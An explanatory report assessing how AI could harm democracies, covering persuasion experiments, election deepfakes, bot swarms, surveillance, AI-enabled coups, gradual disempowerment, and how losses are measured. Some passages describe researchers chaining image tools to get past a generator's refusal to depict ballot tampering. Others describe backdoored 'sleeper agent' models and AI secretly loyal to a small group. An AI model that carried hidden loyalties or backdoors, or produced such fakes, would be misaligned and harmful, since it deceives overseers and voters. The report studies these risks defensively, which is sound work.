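The AI won largely by writing more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. Debaters who had practised against it still trailed by 4.1 points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed. People were also poor at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

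In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than a control conversation, and the canvassers raised 7 pence more. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though giving away part of a small bonus is easier than changing one's vote.

Most of the change did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

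### Why the effect shrinks in an election

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) treats exposure to a message and acceptance of it as separate steps, because a chatbot has to reach voters before it can persuade them. Laboratory experiments measure acceptance, since the researchers arrange the exposure themselves.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot raises a candidate's support by 5 percentage points among the voters who talk to it, and that 4% of voters do. Support across the whole electorate would rise by 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 0.2 points. With 30 million voters, 1.2 million would talk to the chatbot and 60,000 would change their vote. If they all switched from the main rival, the gap between the two candidates would change by 0.4 points, which could decide a very close election but not most elections.

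Real figures could easily be lower. A 5-point move on a preference scale does not mean that 5% of people change their vote, because someone who moves from 20 to 25 still prefers the same candidate. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that only 14% of the effect remained after several months. If the same share remained on polling day, the 0.2 points would fall to about 0.03. A rival campaign could also use its own chatbot to offset the effect.

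Reaching 4% of voters would be hard, because the policy conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes and the researchers paid people to take part. Cost is less of an obstacle. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. Persuading 60,000 people with chatbots would therefore cost $2.9–4.4 million, if a campaign could find enough people willing to talk to them.

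The company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because people already come to it with questions. In a survey reported in AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. If a company tilted its answers enough to raise one candidate's support by 1 point among 40% of voters, that candidate's overall support would rise by 0.4 points, twice the effect of the campaign above. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power in this way. The experiments do not show that any company has done this, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a small tilt.

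### The US midterms of 3 November 2026

American campaigns spent over $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures reported in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Wesleyan's project, which tracks political advertising, had counted $19.7 million by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026) and just under $80 million by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). It found the advertisements through news reports, on-screen disclaimers and its own monitoring, and said its totals were an undercount.

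These figures show that AI advertising has become normal, but they don't measure what AI added. Much of the money presumably bought airtime, which a campaign would also have needed for an advertisement with actors.

More than 90% of the spending on AI-generated political advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. One fake video showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible, and he won anyway. Strategists thought many of the advertisements were too absurd to persuade anyone. But the advertisements might have helped Republicans a little, because the Democrats won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, and an effect of 0.2 points would be too small to detect in such a result.

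Foreign governments tried to influence the vote too, but US intelligence agencies judged their efforts minimal overall. CNA reports no sign that anyone hacked voting systems or altered ballot counts. It also quotes Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, who cautioned that some attempts might have gone unnoticed or been quietly stopped.

Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that the bigger threat was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot measure. A calm election doesn't rule this out, but showing that AI causes it would require measuring trust over several years and separating AI's effect from the other reasons people distrust politicians.

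### Chatbots as sources and as forgers

Some of the harm to voters could come from ordinary mistakes. Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit, tested seven chatbots and search tools in October 2026. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. About one in three answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or out of date, compared with one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some safeguards might not have been active because the researchers had partly used a connection meant for software developers. The researchers said they had checked the ordinary website and got comparable results.

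Another group, Forum AI, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, according to AFP. The first group found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all its questions. The two groups tested different models and may have counted errors differently, so neither percentage is a general error rate for chatbots. Both studies found answers that gave wrong deadlines, and a voter who relies on one may miss the chance to vote. If the mistakes are random, they will not consistently favour one party.

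The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested whether chatbots would help spread lies about elections. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, its researcher Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026) reports that six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims, such as stories about rigged voting machines. But every tool the researchers asked for fake images, video or audio produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and an official-looking memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes, even those they had made.

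Some safeguards were easy to get around. The image generator Runway produced a picture of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, so the researchers gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots. When they repeated their tests in October, ChatGPT had improved and drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes. But Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's tool produced a fake presidential order that it had refused to make in April.

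These tests are good evidence that almost anyone can now make a convincing election fake. They cannot show how many people would see it, or whether anyone who did not already think elections were rigged would believe it.

### Networks of fake people

A lie is more convincing if many people seem to believe it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which first circulated in 2025, Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues apply this idea to networks of AI-run accounts. Each account has its own personality and memory, and the accounts join online communities, gain acceptance and adjust their messages as people respond. Real members could come to think that most other members share an opinion that is actually rare, then change their own views or stop voicing them.

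Older bot networks were easier to spot because many accounts posted the same words. AI can give each account a different voice and keep it going for months at little cost. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to converse with members of the public.

The networks found in 2026 were much cruder than the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear, and few reached real voters. CNA reports that Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to produce or promote more than 150,000 posts about American, Israeli and French politics. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles. Successful networks would be harder to find, though, so the known cases may be the least successful ones.

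According to Ahmed, an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. This was a better way to reach readers than building an audience, because the outlets already had one. But most of the articles were about relations between the United States and Iran, not the midterms.

Fake people can also mislead other AI systems. NewsGuard, which monitors disinformation, found that three AI tools repeated an accusation of sexual misconduct against Talarico made in an apparently altered video in October. When AFP later repeated the test, the tools cited fact-checkers. For a short time, voters who asked these tools an ordinary question about the candidate could have received a false claim that most of them had never seen.

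### Doubting real evidence

If people know that AI can fake any picture, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". Jackson and Conroy's *Apocalypse later?* recounts that in August 2024 Trump claimed Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd at her rally. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own photographs. A similar claim about a secret recording of a minister taking a bribe would be harder to disprove, because few people would have witnessed the bribe.

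This pathway could matter more to the takeover case than persuasion does. If citizens cannot agree that officials stuffed ballot boxes, they will struggle to organise against those officials. A ruler who rigs an election therefore only needs to convince people that nobody can know whether it was fair.

In a survey reported by KPBS, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. This concern doesn't show that they had lost trust, since worried voters may simply check claims more carefully. Distrust also has other sources. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026) that the president and his administration had repeated many falsehoods about elections, and that many local election officials no longer trusted the federal government enough to accept its help.

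### Romania's annulled election

People often cite Romania as the first country to annul an election because of AI. On 6 December 2024, its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, two days before the planned run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, had come first with about 23% of the vote and declared no campaign spending. Intelligence documents that the president had just declassified described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and influencers who took undisclosed payments to promote him.

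The court's ruling referred to the opaque use of artificial intelligence in the campaign, but the declassified documents mainly described coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The algorithm is AI in a broad sense, but it is the same one that recommends ordinary videos, and a campaign like this doesn't need a chatbot or a deepfake. The documents also didn't establish how many votes the campaign had won. The vote count was not in doubt, since the court had confirmed the result after a recount four days before it annulled the election.

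Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu, which complicated the account of a foreign operation. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone.

Romania's experience therefore only weakly supports the claim that AI can steal an election, but it is good evidence that suspected online manipulation can lead a court to cancel one. The annulment discarded more than nine million votes. Romanians voted again in May 2025, but the authorities barred Georgescu from running. A government that wanted to stay in power could make the same accusation in bad faith and never hold a new election.

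### The case that fears about misinformation are overblown

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that generative AI would do little to make misinformation worse. It addressed three common fears, the first being that AI would produce more false content. The paper argued that this would have little effect because most people see little of what already exists, and a small minority who want it consume most of it. It also argued that better fakes would add little, since an old photograph with a false caption often works well enough, and that there was little evidence that using AI to tailor messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive.

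Later evidence mostly supports them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring adds very little, and the foreign campaigns of 2026 produced plenty of content but reached few readers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They also argued that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

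The sceptics' case is weaker for conversations with chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with a chatbot was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, whereas Simon, Altay and Mercier were mainly concerned with content that people read or watch. Their argument about demand is also weaker when voters use chatbots for information, because a person who asks how to vote isn't looking for misinformation.

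These sceptical arguments about misinformation all depend on voters being able to ignore or disbelieve a message. A camera can recognise a protester whether or not she trusts it, and a government can replace soldiers with AI without persuading them of anything. The arguments therefore don't apply to the pathways that act on the state, and a sceptic would need separate objections to those.

### Surveillance and censorship

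Watching a whole population used to take a huge workforce. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of some 16 million people. At the same ratio, the government in the takeover case would need about 280,000. AI can read messages, recognise faces and work out who knows whom with far fewer people, which saves money and leaves fewer employees who might leak a secret or warn a friend.

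The best evidence that AI surveillance helps rulers comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The study supports the claim that AI helps an established authoritarian government stay in power, but it is only indirect evidence about democracies because China has no competitive national elections.

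AI surveillance also makes mistakes. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of a population of 50 million would put 50,000 innocent people under suspicion. In a democracy with independent courts, mistakes on that scale could end the programme, but a government that wanted to frighten people might tolerate them.

Censorship also depends on human labour. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. A simple keyword filter cannot reliably make that distinction, so censors had to read the posts themselves, but a language model can read all of them. It can also learn the new code words people will invent to avoid censorship, and may do so before a protest has time to grow.

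### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190–0 against the decree, and he lifted it within about six hours. A special forces commander later testified that he had been ordered to drag lawmakers out and had not done so. Yoon had the legal authority to command the army, but he depended on soldiers to carry out his orders.

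In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 through the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the premise that anyone who seizes power has traditionally needed many other people to cooperate. They worry about what happens when AI lets a leader do without that cooperation. History supports the premise fairly well. South Korea is a recent example, and in August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament during a coup attempt that soon collapsed.

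Their next premise is that AI will become able to do the work of those people, including planning operations, running government departments and controlling weapons. Replacing soldiers is still mostly a forecast. Armed drones can attack a building, but nobody has shown that machines could hold a capital city for a month without human crews, mechanics and fuel drivers. Replacing officials is more plausible because much of their work is reading and writing documents. A government might never need a robot army if software could disqualify opposition candidates and cut off their funding without a clerk's approval.

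They also have to show that these AI systems would obey a small group instead of the law. They describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could order systems built to follow his instructions, much as he might appoint loyal generals.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to train a model could make it serve him while it appears to serve everyone.
- **Exclusive access.** The leaders of an AI company or a government project could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

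Laboratory experiments provide some evidence for secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a model can hide a harmful behaviour, though loyalty to a person across many different tasks would be more complicated. In a later experiment at Anthropic, auditors looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three of the four teams found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Inspection can therefore work, but it depends on auditors being given access.

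If all three premises hold, a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and that no single group control the most capable systems.

A ruler with an army of machines would still need engineers, who could refuse orders or sabotage equipment. But there would be far fewer people to watch and pay, and they might all work in one building. Rivals' AI could also help check the ruler's power if courts, opposition parties and regional governments had similar systems, which is a good reason to spread access before a crisis. It would not help against someone who had secretly gained a lead in AI.

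A third objection, which follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will be adopted slowly, is that armies will not trust AI with weapons for a long time. Armies do test equipment carefully, but fear of a foreign enemy could hurry them, and a ruler who feared his own officers would have another reason to rush. A ruler can also end competitive elections without using the army, by capturing courts and newspapers. In the takeover case, AI would account only for the part of the democratic decline that people in the courts, the civil service or the army would otherwise have stopped.

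### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their government even if nobody tried to take it from them. It starts from the idea that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, work in offices and fight wars. A government that treats these people badly enough may face strikes, unpaid taxes or a mutiny.

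If AI systems could do most of this work more cheaply than people, each ministry and company would have a reason to use them, and one that held back might fall behind its rivals. The state would come to depend more on taxes from the businesses that own the AI and less on taxes from wages. Citizens could still vote, but if the government ignored the result, they could no longer put much pressure on it by withholding their work or taxes.

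The effects also spread between institutions. Companies that earn most of the money can pay for lobbying that shapes the law, and AI that produces most news and entertainment can influence what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people trying to correct one of these systems would find that the others had changed too. People might eventually be unable to regain control, although whether the loss of control could be permanent is a separate question.

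Oil-rich countries provide something close to a historical test of the claim about taxes, because their governments also depend less on their citizens' work. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the government's source of revenue. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its schools, police and army, so this comparison doesn't cover the full scenario.

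There is less evidence for the other steps. Organisations are adopting AI, but in 2026 people still did most of the governing, and nobody has observed a state that could function without them. People might also respond as they lose influence, for instance by voting to tax AI companies or to keep humans in certain jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters may act too late, because each step looks harmless or even helpful at the time.

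Another possible safeguard is AI that faithfully serves its user. A citizen could learn from it that a new law would weaken her vote, and organise with others to oppose the law. But the AI would not restore the leverage citizens had when the state needed their work, because a general strike has little effect if machines already do the strikers' jobs.

Gradual disempowerment would be especially hard for officials to monitor because it has no plot to uncover and may break no laws. They could still track some of the steps, such as changes in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages or in the number of government decisions that no person reviews. They could also estimate how many people would have to agree before the army could act against parliament, and whether that number is falling.

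## Measuring an outage and measuring a loss of democracy

Anyone who puts the payments case or the takeover case on a risk register has to say how large it is. The basic method for both is to estimate how far things fell below normal, for how long and for how many people.

### Lost service

In 2003 the engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a community withstands an earthquake. They graphed the quality of its infrastructure over time, from 0% to 100%. The line drops when the earthquake hits and climbs as people make repairs. The area between the line and 100% is the community's loss, so a deep but brief failure can count as much as a shallow one that lasts for months.

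To compare outages in places of different sizes, officials can multiply this area by the number of people affected:

lost service = N × ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

N is the number of people, Q(t) is the share of normal service available at time t, and the integral adds up the shortfall until service is back to normal. In the payments case, 50 million people have no service for four days, so the loss is 50 million × 4 = 200 million person-days. A fallback that kept 30% of payments going would reduce the loss to 140 million person-days, and officials could weigh that reduction against the cost of the fallback.

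Officials have to decide what level of payments counts as normal. Shops take more payments on a Saturday than on a Tuesday, so the fairest comparison is with the same days in an ordinary week. Officials also have to choose whether to count payments by number or by value. Banks send one another a few very large payments, so a system that processed only those could still handle most of the usual value while people could not make everyday purchases.

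The total also doesn't show how long each person went without the service. A one-hour stoppage for 4.8 billion people adds up to 200 million person-days too, but most of them would barely notice. A register should give the duration and the number of people as well as the total. It should also list different services separately, because a day without water is worse than a day without card payments.

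### Lost output, insured losses and deaths

Lost service measures how much of a service people went without, but not how much that harmed them. Lost output, the $6 billion in the payments case, is the value of the goods and services the country would have produced without the outage.

The usual mistake in measuring an outage is to count postponed purchases as lost. Someone who cannot buy shoes on Tuesday may buy them on Saturday. Suppose output falls $9 billion below normal during a four-day outage, then rises $3 billion above normal over the next month as customers catch up. The country has lost $6 billion, but anyone who stopped counting on the fourth day would report $9 billion. Restaurants recover less of their lost sales than shoe shops do, since few people make up for missed lunches by eating extra ones later.

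Adding up lost sales causes a second error. A shop that fails to sell a $100 coat still has the coat, which it may have bought for $60. If an analyst adds the shop's lost $100 to the manufacturer's lost $60, the analyst counts $60 of the coat's value twice. Economists avoid this by counting only the value that each business adds.

Even a correct figure for lost output leaves out harm that has no price, such as the hours a parent spends looking for a shop that will accept an IOU. It also doesn't show who lost the money. The average loss is $120 per person, but a civil servant might lose nothing while a market trader loses most of a week's income.

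Insured loss is the part of the total loss that insurers pay. People often quote it because insurers publish estimates quickly, but it can be a small fraction of the total. If insurers covered 15% of the $6 billion, they would pay $900 million. Someone who mistook this for the total would put the payments case below California's $1 billion limit, even if the law counted lost output.

Deaths are difficult to count for a different reason. Researchers often estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. This works for a severe heatwave or a pandemic, but not for the payments case. If nine people in every thousand die each year, a country of 50 million has about 4,900 deaths in any four days. Chance alone could easily change that number by 100, so twelve extra deaths would not be detectable in the total. Investigators could find them only by tracing each death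 to its cause, such as a patient being unable to pay for insulin, and they would miss any death that nobody thought to connect with the stoppage.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage shows how these measures work on a real event. On 19 July 2024 (UTC), CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that made customers' Windows machines crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread despite this small share because CrowdStrike's customers include many organisations that run critical services.

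The number of crashed devices is a poor measure of lost service, because a crashed laptop might delay one accountant while a crashed airport computer might delay thousands of passengers. To measure lost service, an analyst would need to know how many flights, hospital appointments and bank transactions failed each day.

The analyst would also need to know how quickly service returned. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed needed manual repair. On 25 July the company's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the programs that run on customers' machines, were back online. His figure may include machines that never crashed.

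Even if the 97% figure referred only to the crashed machines, it would not be enough to calculate the loss. Suppose all 8.5 million stopped at once and 97% were working six days later. If engineers repaired them at a steady rate, the loss was about 26 million device-days. If they repaired half on the first day and the rest more slowly, it was about 18 million.

The most quoted estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), published five days after the outage. Parametrix sells insurance against failures of digital services, so it has an interest in the subject. Its estimate covers the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that these direct losses are lost revenue and increased expenses.

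Parametrix based the figure on records of cloud services' past performance, its knowledge of what interruptions cost, and live monitoring of 6,000 technology businesses. The figure was a model estimate that nobody had yet been able to check against the companies' accounts.

The losses were very uneven. About a quarter of Fortune 500 companies lost money, including all six airlines and roughly three quarters of the companies in health care and banking. Health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banking at $1.15 billion. The airlines lost about $860 million, or 1.7 days' revenue, while manufacturers lost $36 million, or less than six minutes' revenue. Officials deciding whom to help first would need the figures by sector, because a national average would hide nearly all of this variation.

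Health care is also where postponed activity could matter most. A hospital that cancels a knee operation on Friday may perform it two weeks later and receive the same payment. Five days after the outage, it was too early to know how much of this work hospitals would recover, so the true loss of revenue could be smaller than the estimate. Neither figure would include the patient's two weeks of waiting in pain.

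Fortune (2024) reported insured-loss estimates by two other firms, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk analysts CyberCube. It also quoted Delta Air Lines' chief executive on what the outage had cost the airline.

| Source of estimate | Amount | What it covers | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the Fortune 500, except Microsoft | Parametrix |
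| Parametrix | $540 million–$1.08 billion | The insured part of those losses | Parametrix |
| CyberCube | $400 million–$1.5 billion | Losses to the cyber insurance market | Cybersecurity Dive |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million–$1 billion | Insured losses | Fortune |
| Delta Air Lines | $500 million | Its own costs | Fortune |

Insurers expected to pay so little partly because large companies often agree to bear the first part of any loss themselves, and because their policy limits were low compared with what an outage could cost. The outage was also fairly short, and some policies gave less cover for a mistake than for an attack. An AI-run attack that caused the same damage might therefore produce a larger insured loss, although customers would be no worse off.

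If insurers everywhere paid between $300 million and $1.5 billion, and this was 10–20% of the damage, the worldwide total was between $1.5 billion and $15 billion. But the lower figure is less than the estimate for the Fortune 500 alone, so the estimates are not all consistent. A careful register entry would record a loss of roughly $5 billion for the largest American companies and note that there is no reliable total for everyone else.

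If Delta's figure of $500 million is right, Parametrix's estimate leaves only about $360 million in losses for the other five airlines combined. That is possible, because the outage hit Delta unusually hard. But Delta had hired a lawyer to seek compensation, which gave it a reason to estimate its losses generously, and it may have included costs that Parametrix left out.

### How V-Dem scores a democracy

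Researchers rely largely on expert judgement to measure how much democracy a country has lost, because the loss doesn't appear in company accounts. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, produces the best-known scores based on such judgement. Its Liberal Democracy Index could supply the score in the takeover case.

The process starts with questionnaires. For most questions, about five experts on a country choose between written descriptions. In one example from *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), experts rate violence between civilians at an election from 0, for widespread violence, to 4, for a peaceful election.

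Experts have different standards, so one may choose "somewhat" where another would choose "not really". V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model that treats each rating as an imperfect measurement of a continuous quantity. The model uses the experts' agreements and disagreements to estimate where each expert draws the line between categories and how reliable each one is. Some experts rate several countries, and many also rate invented cases, which helps the model put countries on the same scale.

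V-Dem then combines the answers into an electoral score and a liberal score. The electoral score, called the Electoral Democracy Index, covers clean elections, elected officials, the right to vote, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The liberal score covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties, which limit what a government can do between elections. With E for the electoral score and L for the liberal one, the formula is:

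Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The first two terms give a country some credit for either kind of protection. The third multiplies the two, so good courts count for more when elections are also free. The project's researchers chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5, about the minimum for a democracy, and a perfect liberal score would get 0.5 overall.

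Suppose the takeover country starts with an electoral score of 0.80 and a liberal score of 0.87. The formula gives an index of 0.70. If the two scores fall to 0.45 and 0.46, the index falls to 0.25.

V-Dem publishes a range around each score. According to the V-Dem Institute's *V-Dem Methodology*, the range contains 68% of the probability, so the true value has about a one in three chance of lying outside it. V-Dem treats a change as significant if the ranges before and after do not overlap.

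Suppose the range in the takeover case extends 0.04 either side of the score, which drops by 0.075 a year. After one year the original and new ranges still overlap slightly (0.66–0.74 and 0.585–0.665), but after two years they no longer do. With 95% ranges, which are about twice as wide, officials would have to wait until the third year for the ranges to separate. The choice of range could therefore delay a warning by a year, during which the government could replace more judges.

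There are some reasons to trust the scores. Coppedge and colleagues found that the electoral index correlates at 0.85 and 0.90 with two older measures of democracy. They also tested whether experts' personal characteristics predicted their ratings and found only one consistent effect, that experts from a country rated it more harshly than outside experts did.

Democracy indices can agree because their experts share the same impressions. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective evidence, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers disputed this, partly because a ruler can weaken a democracy in ways that election results do not show. The disagreement matters less for the takeover case, because objective measures would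 also show the end of competitive elections.

### When a fall counts as autocratization

V-Dem has a separate rule for deciding when a decline is an episode of autocratization. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, set it out as follows:

- The episode can start when the electoral score falls by at least 0.01 in a year.
- It counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10.
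- It ends if the score rises by 0.03 in a year or 0.10 over five years, or if five years pass without a further fall.

The five-year limit matches the typical time between elections, according to V-Dem Institute's *get_eps*. Researchers can change any of these numbers and use an online tool, described in V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*, to see how the list of episodes changes.

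In the takeover case, the electoral score falls by about 0.06 a year. The total decline passes 0.10 in the second year, which V-Dem would identify as an episode that started in the first year. V-Dem publishes each year's score the following March, so the public would get this warning more than two years into a six-year takeover.

The rule uses the electoral score alone, so a government that weakened the courts but left elections, the press and political parties untouched would not trigger it. An official relying on the rule would also need to watch the liberal score.

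By this rule, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries as autocratizing at the end of 2025 and 18 as democratizing. The autocratizing countries contained 41% of the world's population, a record. The report also counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, though the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95 because some countries are close to the dividing line. None of these figures measures the effect of AI.

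The size of the global decline in democracy depends on how researchers take the average. If every country counts equally, the index has fallen 10% from its peak in 2012 and is back to its 1995 level. If every person counts equally, it has fallen 30% from its peak in 2003 and is back to its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues prefer to count people, because democracy is rule by the people and progress in the Seychelles does not make up for decline in India. That is a good argument for counting people when measuring how many are affected, but counting countries is better for measuring how often democracies fail.

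The V-Dem Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* describes democracy as relatively stable in the vast majority of countries between 2024 and 2025. The largest fall was in the United States, whose Liberal Democracy Index score dropped by 0.18.

A count of autocratizing countries can also fall because a country has stopped declining without recovering. In the takeover case, the score stops falling after six years and stays at 0.25. After five more years, V-Dem would mark the episode as finished, although citizens would still be unable to vote the government out. Nord and colleagues point out that Russia and Türkiye left the list in this way. To measure harm that continues after the decline stops, officials need to count the years people spend at the lower score.

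### Index-years

An index-year is a loss of one full point on the democracy index for one year. Like lost service, the loss is the area between a normal level and the actual level over time. Multiplying it by the population gives person-index-years.

In the takeover case, the score falls by 0.45 in a straight line over six years. The loss over that period is the area of a triangle, ½ × 6 × 0.45 = 1.35 index-years. If there is no recovery for ten more years, the country loses another 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 index-years. The total is 5.85 index-years, or 292.5 million person-index-years for 50 million people.

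If democracy returns at once after two years instead of ten, the second part is 0.9 index-years and the total is 2.25 index-years, or 112.5 million person-index-years. The takeover is identical in both versions, but the longer version does 2.6 times as much harm. More than three quarters of its loss comes after the score has stopped falling. A register that recorded only the fall from 0.70 to 0.25 would leave out this later loss.

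Analysts who use yearly scores and add up the shortfall at the end of each of the six years get 1.575 instead of 1.35, because this treats each year's worst day as if it lasted all year. These calculations also assume that the score would have stayed at 0.70 without the takeover. If the country was already in slow decline, less of the loss would be due to the takeover.

A more serious problem is that index-years give every step on the index equal weight. Maerz and colleagues doubt that a change of 0.05 means the same in Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02 in 2019, as in Denmark, which scored 0.90. A rise of 0.05 would more than triple Saudi Arabia's score, while a fall of 0.05 in Denmark might mean a weaker freedom of information law.

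V-Dem's statistical model solves only part of this problem. Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' original categories are not evenly spaced, and the model converts them to a continuous scale. But that does not show that equal steps on the final index matter equally to the people living in a country. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 might include the last election the opposition could have won, while a fall from 0.35 to 0.25 might make an already hopeless election slightly worse.

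The size of a step also depends on the formula, even when the expert ratings are the same. With the illustrative scores above, V-Dem's formula gives a fall of 0.45, a simple average of the electoral and liberal scores gives 0.38, and multiplying the two gives 0.49. The total loss over sixteen years would be about 247 million person-index-years with the average and 318 million with the product.

Multiplying by population can also produce odd comparisons. A fall of 0.045 in a country of 500 million over the same period would give the same total as the takeover case. But a slightly less independent court in a very large country is not equivalent to the end of competitive elections in a smaller one.

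Index-years are therefore best for comparing versions of one event, such as the same takeover lasting two years longer. To compare countries, a register should also record a fact that doesn't depend on the scale, such as whether the opposition can still win an election. That fact would also make a better threshold than a score, because a government could dispute for years whether its score was 0.48 or 0.52.

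### Converting democracy into money or lives

If officials could express the loss of democracy from a takeover in dollars or deaths, the argument for a separate category would be weaker.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, is the source of the best-known estimate of what democracy is worth in money. They compared countries that became democratic with similar countries that did not, and adjusted for the fact that countries often change their system of government after an economic slump. They estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over roughly 25 years.

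Suppose the country in the takeover case would otherwise have produced $1 trillion a year by then, and that losing democracy reverses the effect. Its output would instead be 1/1.2 of that, which is about $167 billion less. This is almost 28 times the loss in the payments case, and it would recur every year.

This estimate suggests that a takeover without deaths can still have an economic cost, but the number is uncertain. The study treats democracy as something a country either has or lacks, so it gives no value for a fall of 0.45 on an index. Losing democracy also might not simply reverse the effects of gaining it. Maerz and colleagues criticise research that assumes this symmetry, because the factors that accompany democratic gains often differ from those that accompany losses. The effect also takes decades to appear in full, so if democracy returned after two years, the conversion would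 show only a small loss.

The conversion can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether any harm occurred. If incomes rose faster under the new rulers than before, the takeover would count as a benefit, even though citizens had lost the right to remove their government.

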